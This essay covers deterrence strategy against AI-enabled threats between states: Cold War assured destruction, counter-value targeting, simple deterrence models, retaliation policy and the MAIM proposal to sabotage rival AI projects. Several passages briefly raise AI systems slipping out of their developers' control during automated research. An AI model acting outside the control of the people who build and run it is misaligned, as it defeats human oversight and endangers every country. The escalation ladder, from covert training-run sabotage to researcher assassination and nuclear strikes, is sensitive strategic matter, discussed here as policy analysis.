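# Deterrence and counter-value strategy against AI-enabled threats between states

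## Deterrence, counter-value threats and the AI-enabled dangers at issue

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the action look worse than holding back. Governments practiced it long before 1945, but nuclear weapons made it a separate field of study, because two countries that can destroy each other gain far more from preventing a war than from winning one. American strategists developed much of its vocabulary in the 1950s and 1960s.

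Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of deterrence again. A state could use AI to attack another state, to find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, or to gain a lead that no rival could reverse. Writers who worry about an irreversible lead usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers disagree about whether threats can prevent any of this. Some would threaten retaliation, as nuclear powers do today. Others would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Still others doubt that threats would be enough and would not rely on them. Much of the dispute concerns counter-value threats, which target what a state values, such as its people, cities, economy or leadership.

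### Deterrence and compellence

A deterrent threat has several parts and can fail at any of them. *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes these parts in a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The deterring state draws a red line, the act that will bring a response, and must be able to detect when someone crosses it. The state threatens a penalty large enough to offset what the opponent would gain, and the opponent must believe that the state can and would impose it. For Taiwan, the red line is the start of a large-scale Chinese attack, and the threat combines possible American military intervention with severe economic harm.

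The other main use of a threat is to make an opponent do something or stop doing something, which the economist Thomas Schelling called compellence. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, explains that deterrence upholds the status quo, while compellence tries to change behavior that has already begun. Deterrence has failed once the deterring state has to fight, but a state practicing compellence may use limited force as part of the pressure. Lonergan adds that this distinction is Western, and that Russian thinking treats deterrence as a continuum running through peace and war.

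With AI, it is easy for a state to move from deterrence to compellence without noticing. A rival can comply with a threat against launching missiles by continuing not to launch them. To comply with a demand to halt an AI project, it may have to abandon work that is under way and already paid for, which makes the demand compellence even if the state making it calls it deterrence. Setting a red line at a step nobody has yet taken is still deterrence. But AI capabilities improve gradually, so a rival's ordinary progress can carry it past the red line, and the same threat then becomes a demand to turn back.

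In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling focuses mostly on threats that are hard to make believable. He says that some threats are persuasive by themselves, some have to be made persuasive, and some "are bound to look like bluffs." Nobody thought Churchill had calculated whether to fight before he promised to fight on the beaches. By contrast, declaring war on Germany over Poland was a policy decision that could have gone the other way. A threat also has to include a promise not to punish an opponent that complies, because an opponent that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply.

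### Punishment, denial and the choice of targets

Glenn Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial as part of an attempt to connect discouraging an attack with being able to repel one, which strategists had treated separately. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gain even if the action succeeded, such as economic sanctions after an invasion. Deterrence by denial convinces the opponent that the action would fail, for instance by arming the country it might invade. MIRI, drawing on the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr, notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. However, denial may have to make failure nearly certain, because an opponent who wants something badly enough will accept a poor chance of getting it.

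A second choice is what to target. A counterforce threat is aimed at a state's weapons and the means of using them, such as missile silos, submarine bases and command posts, while a counter-value threat is aimed at what the state values. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) explain why this choice shapes a whole arsenal in *Planning for the Unthinkable*, a survey of nuclear targeting for the Federation of American Scientists. Counterforce targets may be hardened, buried or mobile, so destroying them takes many capable weapons. Cities and factories are fewer and simpler targets, so a small arsenal can threaten them.

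The survey objects to treating counter-value as a synonym for "city-busting", because a state with a large arsenal could also aim at economic and political infrastructure. The line between counter-value and counterforce is also blurred, since many military targets are in or near cities and strikes of either kind would kill millions. Kristensen and colleagues list leadership among typical counterforce targets, but it can also be a counter-value target. A threat to a regime's leaders is counterforce if its purpose is to stop them giving orders, and counter-value if it is meant to make them fear for their lives or their hold on power.

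Any counter-value threat rests on a guess about what a country's leaders value. In *Countervalue Reimagined* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Steve Speece, an American intelligence officer, argues that the Cold War measures, deaths and factories destroyed, fit modern China badly. He reasons that an autocrat depends on a small elite and that much of the Chinese elite's wealth is in real estate, so a threat to real estate values would be more effective. He includes non-nuclear means such as cyber operations and freezing foreign assets. Speece offers no case in which this sort of threat changed a government's mind, so his argument is only about incentives. It does show that a state can make a counter-value threat without threatening to kill a city's population.

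### How assured destruction became policy

At the start of the 1960s, the United States had no settled policy of threatening cities. In *No Cities*, a June 1962 speech at the University of Michigan, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said the Western alliance was strong enough to plan for a nuclear war that would "preserve the fabric of our societies." The United States would aim its forces at Soviet forces and keep enough in reserve to destroy Soviet society, which would give Moscow a reason to spare American cities too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), an internal review of his statements, found no known Soviet response to the offer.

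The emphasis had moved by December 1964, when McNamara gave American nuclear forces two tasks in a memorandum to President Johnson, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. "Assured destruction" was the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China as viable societies even after a well-executed surprise attack on American forces. "Damage limitation" was the ability to reduce the harm to the American population if war came anyway. McNamara conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter, but he wrote that it seemed reasonable to assume that killing 55 million people, about a quarter of the Soviet population, and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industrial capacity would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation."

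The memorandum backed this with a damage curve. Given existing Soviet fallout protection, 400 delivered warheads of one megaton each would kill about 68 million people and destroy 74 percent of Soviet industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise the deaths to about 94 million but industrial damage only to 77 percent. McNamara could use the curve to estimate the effect of adding warheads, but not to determine what Soviet leaders feared, so setting the threshold still required judgment.

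Damage limitation lost support largely because of its cost. A 1965 Department of Defense memorandum, *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1975 would kill 130 to 135 million Americans if the United States kept to its approved civil defense program. The most expensive defense package considered against the expected Soviet threat would cost $35.7 billion and reduce deaths to between 50 and 80 million. If the Soviet Union responded with a large buildup, a comparable package would leave 75 to 100 million dead, and the buildup would cost less than the defenses.

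So assured destruction became both the standard the force had to meet and a restraint on its growth. According to the 1964 memorandum, once the United States had the capability, any further increase in offensive forces had to be justified by the damage it would limit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in 1966 that McNamara had "outwardly fallen back" from his no-cities strategy. They also recorded that the budget for strategic offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion to $5.1 billion between fiscal years 1962 and 1967, though they thought the war in Vietnam might explain part of the drop. American plans still included military targets, and McNamara's memoranda continued to count strikes on Soviet bombers and launch sites as a way of limiting damage.

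Published accounts give many different figures for the criterion, for two reasons. First, McNamara's staff changed how they measured industry. According to the 1965 memorandum, the earlier index gave weight to war industries, which were concentrated in few places, so the same attack appeared more damaging than it did under a broader measure of output. That change probably accounts for much of the later drop from two-thirds of industry to half. Second, accounts can confuse the criterion with a famous line from *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco, in which McNamara (1967) said that 400 weapons could destroy "over one-third" of the Soviet population and half of its industry. He was describing what the weapons could do, not the level of destruction he thought necessary, which by then was lower. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, published by the State Department, gives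 the later criterion as 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry, and says that McNamara used the same figures in his annual statements to Congress, citing the one prepared in January 1968.

The threat depended on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. In his speech, McNamara listed the forces that provided it: 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers; 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any moment; and about 600 bombers, about 40 percent of them on high alert. He used "first-strike capability" in its usual sense, the ability to eliminate the other side's second-strike forces, and said no American government could let a rival acquire it.

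McNamara thought the Soviet Union also needed an assured-destruction force. In late 1966, his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* argued against a large missile defense and said Moscow would expand its force if American defenses began to blunt it. He had also told Congress that better-protected Soviet missiles were not necessarily bad news, since a country confident that its forces would survive feels less pressure to fire them early in a crisis. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two states can destroy the other even after being struck first. It can hold whether or not either government has adopted it as a policy.

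### Three dangers that call for different threats

AI could upset these arrangements in several ways, and a threat that suits one danger may be useless against another.

A state might use AI to attack another by breaking into computer networks, developing a biological weapon or directing autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without a human decision each time. The victim would survive most such attacks and could in principle punish the attacker, but this depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack with enough confidence to act. Hacking is a rough precedent. Lonergan observes that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in specific settings, and she expects the same pattern for military AI. Threats against cities suit few of these cases. McNamara told a Senate subcommittee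 in June 1966 that nuclear weapons were fundamental to deterring large-scale attack and "very limited" in deterring anything less. An engineered epidemic might count as a large-scale attack, but a network intrusion would not.

**AI used to find or disable a nuclear arsenal.** AI might help a state locate hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or interfere with the systems through which a government commands its forces. This danger is unusual because it threatens the means of retaliation. A state that has lost its second-strike capability has little left with which to punish an attacker, however firm its resolve. The harm can also begin before anyone attacks, since a government that fears for its forces may disperse them, prepare them to launch faster or use them early. The natural remedy is denial, which here means keeping forces that an attacker cannot be sure of finding. AI may help with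 this too. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could be more useful for deception than for detection, as a "fog of war machine."

**One danger is that a state builds an AI that gives it a decisive advantage**, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. Some authors call this a strategic monopoly. The most discussed route is automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human work. Some call this process an intelligence recursion. The research is dangerous, but it is done at home, often by private companies, and has many uses besides war. A threat has to work before the project succeeds, because the winner might be able to block any retaliation afterward. Some authors therefore propose threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

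Lonergan sees serious obstacles to deterring development of this kind. A government cannot easily forbid something it cannot describe, it may have no reliable sign that a rival is near the tipping point, and if everyone expects an enormous advantage, no threat it can make may be severe enough. She allows that threats against power supplies, data centers or access to advanced chips might still influence a rival's choices. An AI system might also come to act outside the control of the people who built or run it. The state that built it could then be among the victims, so a government that takes this possibility seriously should be less eager to develop such a system.

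The dangers can also overlap. MIRI's example of a decisive advantage is a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal, and the research project that develops it would be the first stage of a disarming strike.

### A test for whether a threat deters

Simple arithmetic shows where a given threat is weak. Suppose a state is considering a forbidden act. Acting would bring a gain, G. There is a chance, q, that the victim detects the act and attributes it correctly, and then a chance, c, that the victim carries out its threat, which would inflict a loss, L. The expected value of acting is G − q × c × L. Holding back may have a cost too, R, such as the risk that a rival does the same thing first. The value of holding back is therefore −R, and the threat deters when acting is worth less than that:

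q × c × L > G + R

Every quantity is as the potential attacker sees it. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Case (invented numbers) | q | c | L | Threat is worth (q × c × L) | G + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 | 18 | 10 + 0 | Deters |
| AI makes the act harder to trace | 0.2 | 0.3 | 100 | 6 | 10 + 0 | Fails |
| Holding back becomes costly | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 | 18 | 10 + 10 | Fails |
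| The gain is enormous, punishment certain | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 150 + 0 | Fails |

In the starting case, the threat deters even though the victim would probably not carry it out, because the loss is large enough to make up for the doubt. This is the appeal of counter-value threats. With L at 1,000, a c of only 0.02 would still give a threat worth 12, enough to deter a gain of 10. However, c may fall as L grows, because a more terrible threat may be harder to believe.

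With c and L as in the starting case, q has to stay above one-third for the threat to deter. An AI-assisted attack that is hard to trace can therefore defeat a threat without weakening the victim's weapons or resolve. Wrongful blame also weakens the threat. If a state that holds back has a chance f of being punished for someone else's act, the threat is worth only (q − f) × c × L. Setting f at 0.3 in the starting case cuts its worth from 18 to 9, which is too low to deter.

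Denial lowers the other side of the inequality. Let p be the chance that the act succeeds, and suppose that only success brings the gain or removes the cost of holding back. The threat then has to exceed p × (G + R). In the earlier example with a gain of 150, even certain punishment was not enough to deter the act. If defenses or sabotage cut p to 0.1, the right-hand side falls to 15, and the original threat, worth 18, is enough.

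MIRI's conditions for successful deterrence correspond fairly well to these terms. A clear red line that others can monitor keeps q high, the deterrer's capability and will determine c and L, and the requirement that the threat outweigh the net gain is the inequality itself. The inequality assumes MIRI's last condition, that the opponent responds to costs and benefits at all. Expected values also leave out attitudes to risk, so a government might hold back out of caution when acting has the higher expected value, or act out of fear when it has the lower.

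A threat can fail to deter a bid for decisive advantage even when the prize is not worth more than the threatened loss. This matters because a gain of 150 may seem implausible if the loss of 100 is the destruction of one's own society on McNamara's scale. The state may expect its new AI to shield it from retaliation, in which case the L it weighs is far below 100. Or it may believe that a rival will gain the advantage first and that the result would be as bad as the punishment. R is then also 100, and even a certain loss of 100 cannot deter an act that promises any gain.

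## The case for threatening retaliation

A government can threaten to retaliate for the harm an attack does, whatever tool the attacker used. If an engineered epidemic killed a million people, the victim could punish the state responsible without knowing whether an AI system or a team of biologists had designed the pathogen. It would still need to know who was responsible, but it would not need to define advanced AI, inspect foreign data centers or match its rival's technology.

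This kind of threat also has a clearer red line than a threat against gradual progress in AI, because both sides would recognize mass death or a national blackout. However, it covers only attacks. A laboratory training a powerful model has not yet harmed anyone, so the threat of retaliation can restrain the race for a decisive advantage only indirectly, by limiting what the winner could do with that advantage.

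### Official policy on non-nuclear attacks

The United States made such a threat explicit in the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*. The review said the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances," which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." Its examples were attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that warn of an attack. The passage does not mention AI, but it covers both an AI-enabled attack on society and an attempt to disable the American arsenal.

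The earlier review, from 2010, had also limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, argues that the added sentences dramatically changed what counts as extreme. Air & Space Forces Magazine took them to cover a debilitating cyberattack or one that badly damaged the power grid. By writing "could include", the department warned that it might use nuclear weapons but did not commit to doing so. It said it was deliberately keeping some ambiguity about what would trigger a nuclear response, and it rejected a no-first-use policy, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

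The United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that lack them and comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a country could use AI to cause an epidemic and remain formally exempt from nuclear retaliation, although the United States reserved the right to change the promise as "non-nuclear strategic attack technologies" develop and spread.

The Biden administration kept the threat but worded it more generally. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* states that nuclear weapons may still help deter "attacks that have strategic effect" in a "narrow range of contingencies." The Congressional Research Service's summary for Congress, also titled *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, quotes a similar phrase, "high consequence, strategic-level attacks." Kristensen and colleagues note that the administration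 also hoped to move eventually toward a "sole purpose" declaration. A declaration that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack would give up the nuclear threat against AI-enabled attacks that use other weapons.

The Trump administration has been reviewing nuclear strategy since March 2026. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that in August Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American strategic forces, said the public policy on nuclear use would not change. But they want more options for limited nuclear strikes. Wilkins's *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, urged the administration in November to drop those plans, warning that leaders may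 see lower-yield weapons as more "usable."

Russia's policy also depends on the effect of an attack. Under a decree that Vladimir Putin signed in 2020, Russia would consider nuclear use "when the existence of the state is under threat," including from large-scale conventional strikes. A temporary blackout would probably not meet that condition, but an AI-enabled attack that threatened to bring down the state might. Many readers thought a 2024 revision lowered the threshold. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that Moscow writes these documents partly to influence foreign debate, and say outsiders do not know how much the revision changed Russian war plans.

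Under their stated policies, the United States might respond to the destruction of its power grid with nuclear weapons, but China would not. Beijing says it will never use nuclear weapons first, which, if true, means it would have to retaliate for a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic by other means. India also pledges no first use, but in 2003 its government made an exception for major attacks with biological or chemical weapons, so it might use nuclear weapons in response to an engineered epidemic but not a cyberattack.

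### Why an intact power grid proves little

Some writers think these threats already work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mainly defend threats to sabotage AI projects, but they also offer evidence that a vague threat of retaliation can deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. No rival seems to want to test that threshold, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

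Successful deterrence could explain why no rival has caused a long blackout in the grid, but rivals may also be unable to cause one or have nothing to gain from one in peacetime. They might already have access to the grid and be saving it for a war. Or they might fear sanctions and conventional strikes enough that the nuclear threat adds nothing. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because the grid had also escaped such an attack before 2018, when the Department of Defense named infrastructure in its nuclear policy.

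Years without an attack are weak evidence that a threat of retaliation works, especially if an attack was unlikely anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a grid attack is 5 percent without an effective threat and 1 percent with one. The chance of ten years without an attack is then about 60 percent if the threat does nothing and about 90 percent if it works. Someone who began evenly divided between the two possibilities should end up about 60 percent confident that the threat works. If the yearly chance was only 1 percent to begin with and an effective threat cuts it to zero, the same ten years should raise that person's confidence from 50 to about 53 percent.

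The Department of Defense used the same reasoning in 2018 to draw a much larger conclusion. It noted that the two world wars killed 80 to 100 million people and gave American nuclear weapons much of the credit for the absence of great-power war since. This may be right, but many other things changed after 1945, and there is only one postwar history to judge from. Kristensen and colleagues are more careful about Ukraine. They find little public evidence that Russia has become more willing to use nuclear weapons, but warn that its restraint so far does not show that Putin will continue to hold back.

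Better evidence would be a record of a government that had the means to attack the grid, seriously considered it and decided against it for fear of retaliation, but Hendrycks and Khoja do not offer one.

### A limit on what an AI leader can demand

The ability to retaliate may also protect a country that has fallen far behind in AI from coercion. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* and later on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They accept that AI could give one state a much stronger economy and military. But as long as a rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, they argue, the leader cannot force it to give up what it cares about most, such as its territory or the survival of its government.

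The argument for threatening retaliation comes from Cold War theorists, including Schelling. They argued that between nuclear powers, the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power. In a crisis, the risk of nuclear war rises until one side backs down, and the side that cares more about the outcome will usually accept more risk.

A simple model shows when this does and doesn't protect the weaker state. If the rival would lose S by giving in and L in a war, it holds out as long as the chance of war is below S ÷ L. The AI leader gains G only if it wins without a war, so it tolerates a risk of up to G ÷ (G + L), where L is now its own loss from war. The numbers in the table are invented, and the rival's loss from war is always 100.

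| The AI leader's demand | Rival's stake | Leader's gain | Leader's loss in a war | Risk the rival tolerates | Risk the leader tolerates | Who backs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the rival's government | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% | 17% | Leader |
| Grant a trade concession | 5 | 20 | 100 | 5% | 17% | Rival |
| Replace the rival's government, with strong defenses protecting the leader | 80 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 80% | Unclear |

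So the weaker state can refuse a demand that threatens its survival, but it may have to give way on smaller things. The third row shows that the leader's defenses would have to cut its losses by 95 percent for its resolve to match the rival's. It is a separate question whether AI could do that by destroying weapons on the ground or intercepting them in flight.

Winter-Levy's examples fit the first row. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited influence over Moscow on matters that Russians consider vital. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries still cannot coerce it on the issues it cares about. This is better evidence than the intact power grid because the stronger side tried to get its way. In 2018 the Department of Defense was still insisting on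 the complete elimination of North Korea's nuclear program. However, North Korea had defied American pressure before its first nuclear test in 2006, so nuclear weapons cannot fully explain its resistance. The interview also cites the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons, so these cases support the broader point that technological superiority does not guarantee obedience.

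Colby, speaking for the country with the strongest AI industry, has come close to accepting this argument. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) quotes him as saying in Omaha that, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate." In a May speech, *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, Colby (2026) also warned against assuming that the balance of resolve favors the United States, because in many plausible conflicts it may favor the adversary, especially near the adversary's territory. He was discussing military strategy in general, not AI.

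If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, both sides have less reason to race. In the earlier inequality, G is smaller because the winner can extract only what a nuclear rival would concede, and R is smaller because the loser can still protect its vital interests. A government that believed this would also have less reason to sabotage a rival's project. The argument therefore matters even to people who never expect anyone to carry out a nuclear threat.

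But the protection covers only states with nuclear weapons and allies whose protectors would fight for them. It also works best against an open demand. A state with far better AI could take over export markets, draw away a rival's allies and penetrate its networks without doing anything that seemed worth a nuclear war, and the rival might gradually end up in a position it would have refused to accept all at once. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy allows that new technologies may "route around nuclear weapons," though he points to the poor record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear powers. Lalwani adds that very fast AI progress "could really change the calculus," since a rival might have no time to protect its forces.

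### How many weapons are enough

A country that is behind in AI will probably be behind in other things as well, so it matters whether it can afford the arsenal it would need to threaten retaliation. Supporters of minimum deterrence say it can, because a state needs only enough surviving weapons to destroy a few things that an attacker would not trade for any likely gain. It doesn't need to match the attacker's arsenal, because it isn't trying to destroy that arsenal. A small force is also less alarming, since a rival has little reason to fear a disarming strike from it.

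The United States has rejected this approach. McNamara turned down the Navy's proposal for a limited "finite deterrence" force in 1961, and the Biden administration said in its 2024 guidance that the country "does not rely on a counter-value or minimum-deterrence approach." Smaller nuclear powers had fewer choices. Britain could not afford enough accurate missiles to destroy Soviet forces, so it planned around the "Moscow criterion," the ability to destroy the Soviet capital and other important cities. It always keeps at least one missile submarine at sea. For decades China had a small, relatively inaccurate force that it would have used only against cities, in retaliation for a nuclear attack.

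France has the most explicit reasoning about how much damage to threaten. Kristensen and colleagues explain that French doctrine has traditionally called for damage "proportionate to the stake of the conflict," which in a general nuclear war would be the destruction of France. France therefore had to threaten at least as much damage as it would suffer, but it did not need to be able to destroy the whole Soviet Union. President Macron said in 2020 that French forces could inflict "absolutely unacceptable damage" on an aggressor's political, economic and military centers.

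This logic is less reassuring when a state could gain a decisive advantage in AI. The Soviet Union might have decided that conquering France was not worth losing Moscow, but a state might accept the loss of a few cities in exchange for permanent world dominance.

American strategists already disagree about how much those few cities matter. Winter-Levy describes two views in the 80,000 Hours interview. Most academics think that if an attack destroyed 90 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons, the remaining 10 percent would still do unbearable damage, so the improvement means little. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been official policy, see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing 20. As Winter-Levy says, no technology can settle how much damage a country would find unacceptable, because that is a political judgment. The 2026 review may bring policy closer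 to the academic view, since NBC News reported that it will emphasize damage limitation less. The Arms Control Association thinks this could help avoid an arms race in long-range weapons, though some in Congress want a larger force.

Even if everyone agreed on the damage required, the size of a minimum force would depend on the opponent's technology. Suppose a state wants ten warheads to reach their targets and expects 80 percent of those that survive a first strike to work and get through. If 20 percent of its arsenal survives, it needs 10 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8), or 63 warheads. If better tracking with AI cuts survival to 5 percent, it needs 250. AI could therefore lead states with small arsenals to build more warheads even if their aims stayed the same.

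States may already be expanding their arsenals to preserve their ability to retaliate. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021, and its defense secretary cited Russian missile defenses as the reason. China's stockpile has grown from just over 200 warheads to more than 600 in about a decade, while China says it keeps only the minimum it needs. Kristensen and colleagues think China may be trying to protect its ability to retaliate against improved American weapons, surveillance and defenses, but they also think it may now want to target military forces.

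They find little public evidence that larger and more varied arsenals deter better. But that doesn't show that small arsenals are enough. Britain and France have been allied with the United States since before they had nuclear weapons, so their safety is weak evidence of what a small arsenal can do alone.

### Threats against wealth and infrastructure

Newer proposals are meant to keep the small target list of minimum deterrence without making mass killing the purpose. Kristensen and colleagues describe one that would target only conventional forces and war-supporting industry, leaving out a rival's nuclear weapons and leaders. The rival would have less reason to keep its weapons on high alert, and the deterring state would need fewer and less capable weapons than for a counterforce strategy. But a large attack of this kind would, like counterforce strikes, kill many civilians.

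In his Small Wars Journal article, Speece bases his proposal to threaten elite real estate on differences between Russia and China. Russia has about 146 million people, compared with 241 million in the Soviet Union in 1965, and relatively few large, dense cities. Once an attack had destroyed those, he argues, planners could do more to restore deterrence by choosing targets for their property value than for the number of people who would die. China's cities, by contrast, are so dense that the United States would struggle to find a nuclear response proportionate to a limited Chinese attack. Choosing targets by property value might give it options that killed fewer people.

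Speece also explains that property matters to an autocratic government because owners cannot move it abroad or hide it, which makes it easy to tax, and because they can borrow against it even if sanctions cut the country off from foreign banks. Even China's half-empty "ghost cities" may be useful to its leaders for these reasons. He admits that ranking places by property value could, in missile defense, favor protecting the Hamptons over the Bronx, which has fourteen times as many people and half the real estate value. He rejects that result and would use property value only to choose between otherwise similar options.

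The non-nuclear version of the plan is more relevant to AI-enabled attacks, since most would be too small for a nuclear response. Cyber operations, conventional strikes or unconventional warfare would first push down Chinese property prices. Freezing the elite's foreign assets would then hurt them more, because their wealth at home would be tied up in property worth less than the debt on it. Banks that held the mortgages might face runs and have to sell assets, and Beijing would find it harder to borrow for a long war.

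The United States may already have some of the means to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues cite reporting that a 2019 update to its strategic war plan included cyberattacks on "the basic workings of society," such as electrical power and communications. If an AI-enabled attack blacked out American cities, Washington could threaten to do the same to the attacker. This threat would be easier to believe than a nuclear one, and carrying it out would do less irreversible harm.

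It is harder to say whether such threats would deter a government. A nuclear strike on expensive property would kill the people living in it, so only the non-nuclear measures clearly avoid mass killing. Those measures would probably hurt ordinary depositors along with the elite, and an autocrat may be able to compensate the small group whose loyalty matters. A major war would also lower property prices by itself, so leaders who had decided to fight would already have accepted that loss. Only the additional loss from the threatened retaliation could deter them.

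The order of the stages is also a problem. Speece wants to disrupt property values early in a conflict so that later measures have more effect. But a threat gives an opponent a reason to stop only while it still has something to lose, and a collapsed property market is hard to restore as a reward for complying. Frozen foreign assets are better suited to bargaining because a government can release them.

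## The case for threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Threats of retaliation do little to stop a state that is still building a superintelligence. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed threatening to sabotage such a project before it was finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to bring a decisive advantage, and that governments would hold back because they expected this. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

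Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that great powers would fall into MAIM whether or not anyone planned it, and they recommended that governments make it stable. Someone could accept the prediction and still think that governments should try to avoid MAIM.

### Why states would turn to sabotage

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds a superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and could endanger every country if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop such a project whichever outcome they expect. Better methods of controlling AI would not reassure them much, because these would make an accident less likely but conquest more feasible.

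The dilemma is this severe only if both dangers are extreme. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had fallen behind, a rival's controlled superintelligence is less frightening. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence. They worry less about any single weapon than about speed, since a state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons faster than its rivals. They also doubt that Russia, for instance, would take much comfort from an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

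The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into one large enough to dominate the other state. They note that most of the leading companies are planning for this, and say governments cannot base their security on the companies being wrong. They also think a developer is most likely to lose control during automated research, because humans would supervise so little of the work. Because both risks are greatest there, they treat automated research as the clearest case for sabotage, though critics doubt that it makes a usable red line.

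States also need to be able to carry out the threat. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could reduce these weaknesses but would fall behind its competitors while doing so.

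If rivals have the motive and the means to sabotage its project, a government that bids for dominance should expect to fail. In the earlier inequality, sabotage mainly lowers p, the chance that the forbidden act succeeds. MAIM is therefore closer to deterrence by denial than to the assured destruction that its name recalls. The vulnerability is also mutual. A government that can stop its rival's project has less to fear from holding back, so R falls as well. A state that could not reach its rival's data centers would lack this reassurance, and might race even though it expected sabotage.

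### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, from mild and secret to severe and open. The lowest rung is espionage, which lets a state learn what its rival is doing but stops nothing by itself. Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders or hackers might degrade a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, and the victim might mistake the damage for a technical fault. That makes a reprisal less likely, but the victim may also not realize that anyone objects to the project.

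Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply are the next step up. The victim then knows that someone is willing to interfere, even if nobody has died. Physical attacks on AI facilities are more escalatory still, and the target country would probably treat them as acts of war.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a longer list of what China might do to an American project. He places the assassination of leading AI researchers between covert sabotage and conventional missile strikes. The list ends with nuclear weapons, including high-altitude detonations that would destroy electronics across much of the continental United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

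The top rung of the original ladder consists of threats against things unrelated to AI. The lower rungs resemble counterforce attacks because they interfere with the project itself. Closing a rival's ports or disrupting its banks would leave the project running, so the threat can work only if the rival's leaders care more about the ports and banks than about the project. That makes top-rung threats counter-value, except for those against the rival's armed forces. Delaney's high-altitude detonation is both counterforce and counter-value, since it would stop the AI project by wrecking much of the economy.

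So MAIM still relies on counter-value threats, but only as a last resort. A state would make these threats after sabotage had failed, when its rival had already shown that it would accept considerable losses to continue. The threatened harm would have to be very large, which would make the threat hard to believe.

### How supporters hope to keep sabotage from becoming war

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss the escalation ladder before they need it. If both sides know that a hacked training run is a warning about AI, the victim is less likely to read it as the start of a general war. They also want governments to say which national security interests an AI project threatens, and to refine the red lines through continuing talks. A state could then signal growing alarm without going straight to missile strikes.

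Another measure is to build data centers away from cities. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people, and Delaney adds that the site should be separate from important military and civilian infrastructure. The idea recalls McNamara's no-cities speech. Remote data centers would make a war over sabotage less deadly. But a less destructive attack is also easier to order, which makes the threat of sabotage more believable and probably makes an actual attack more likely.

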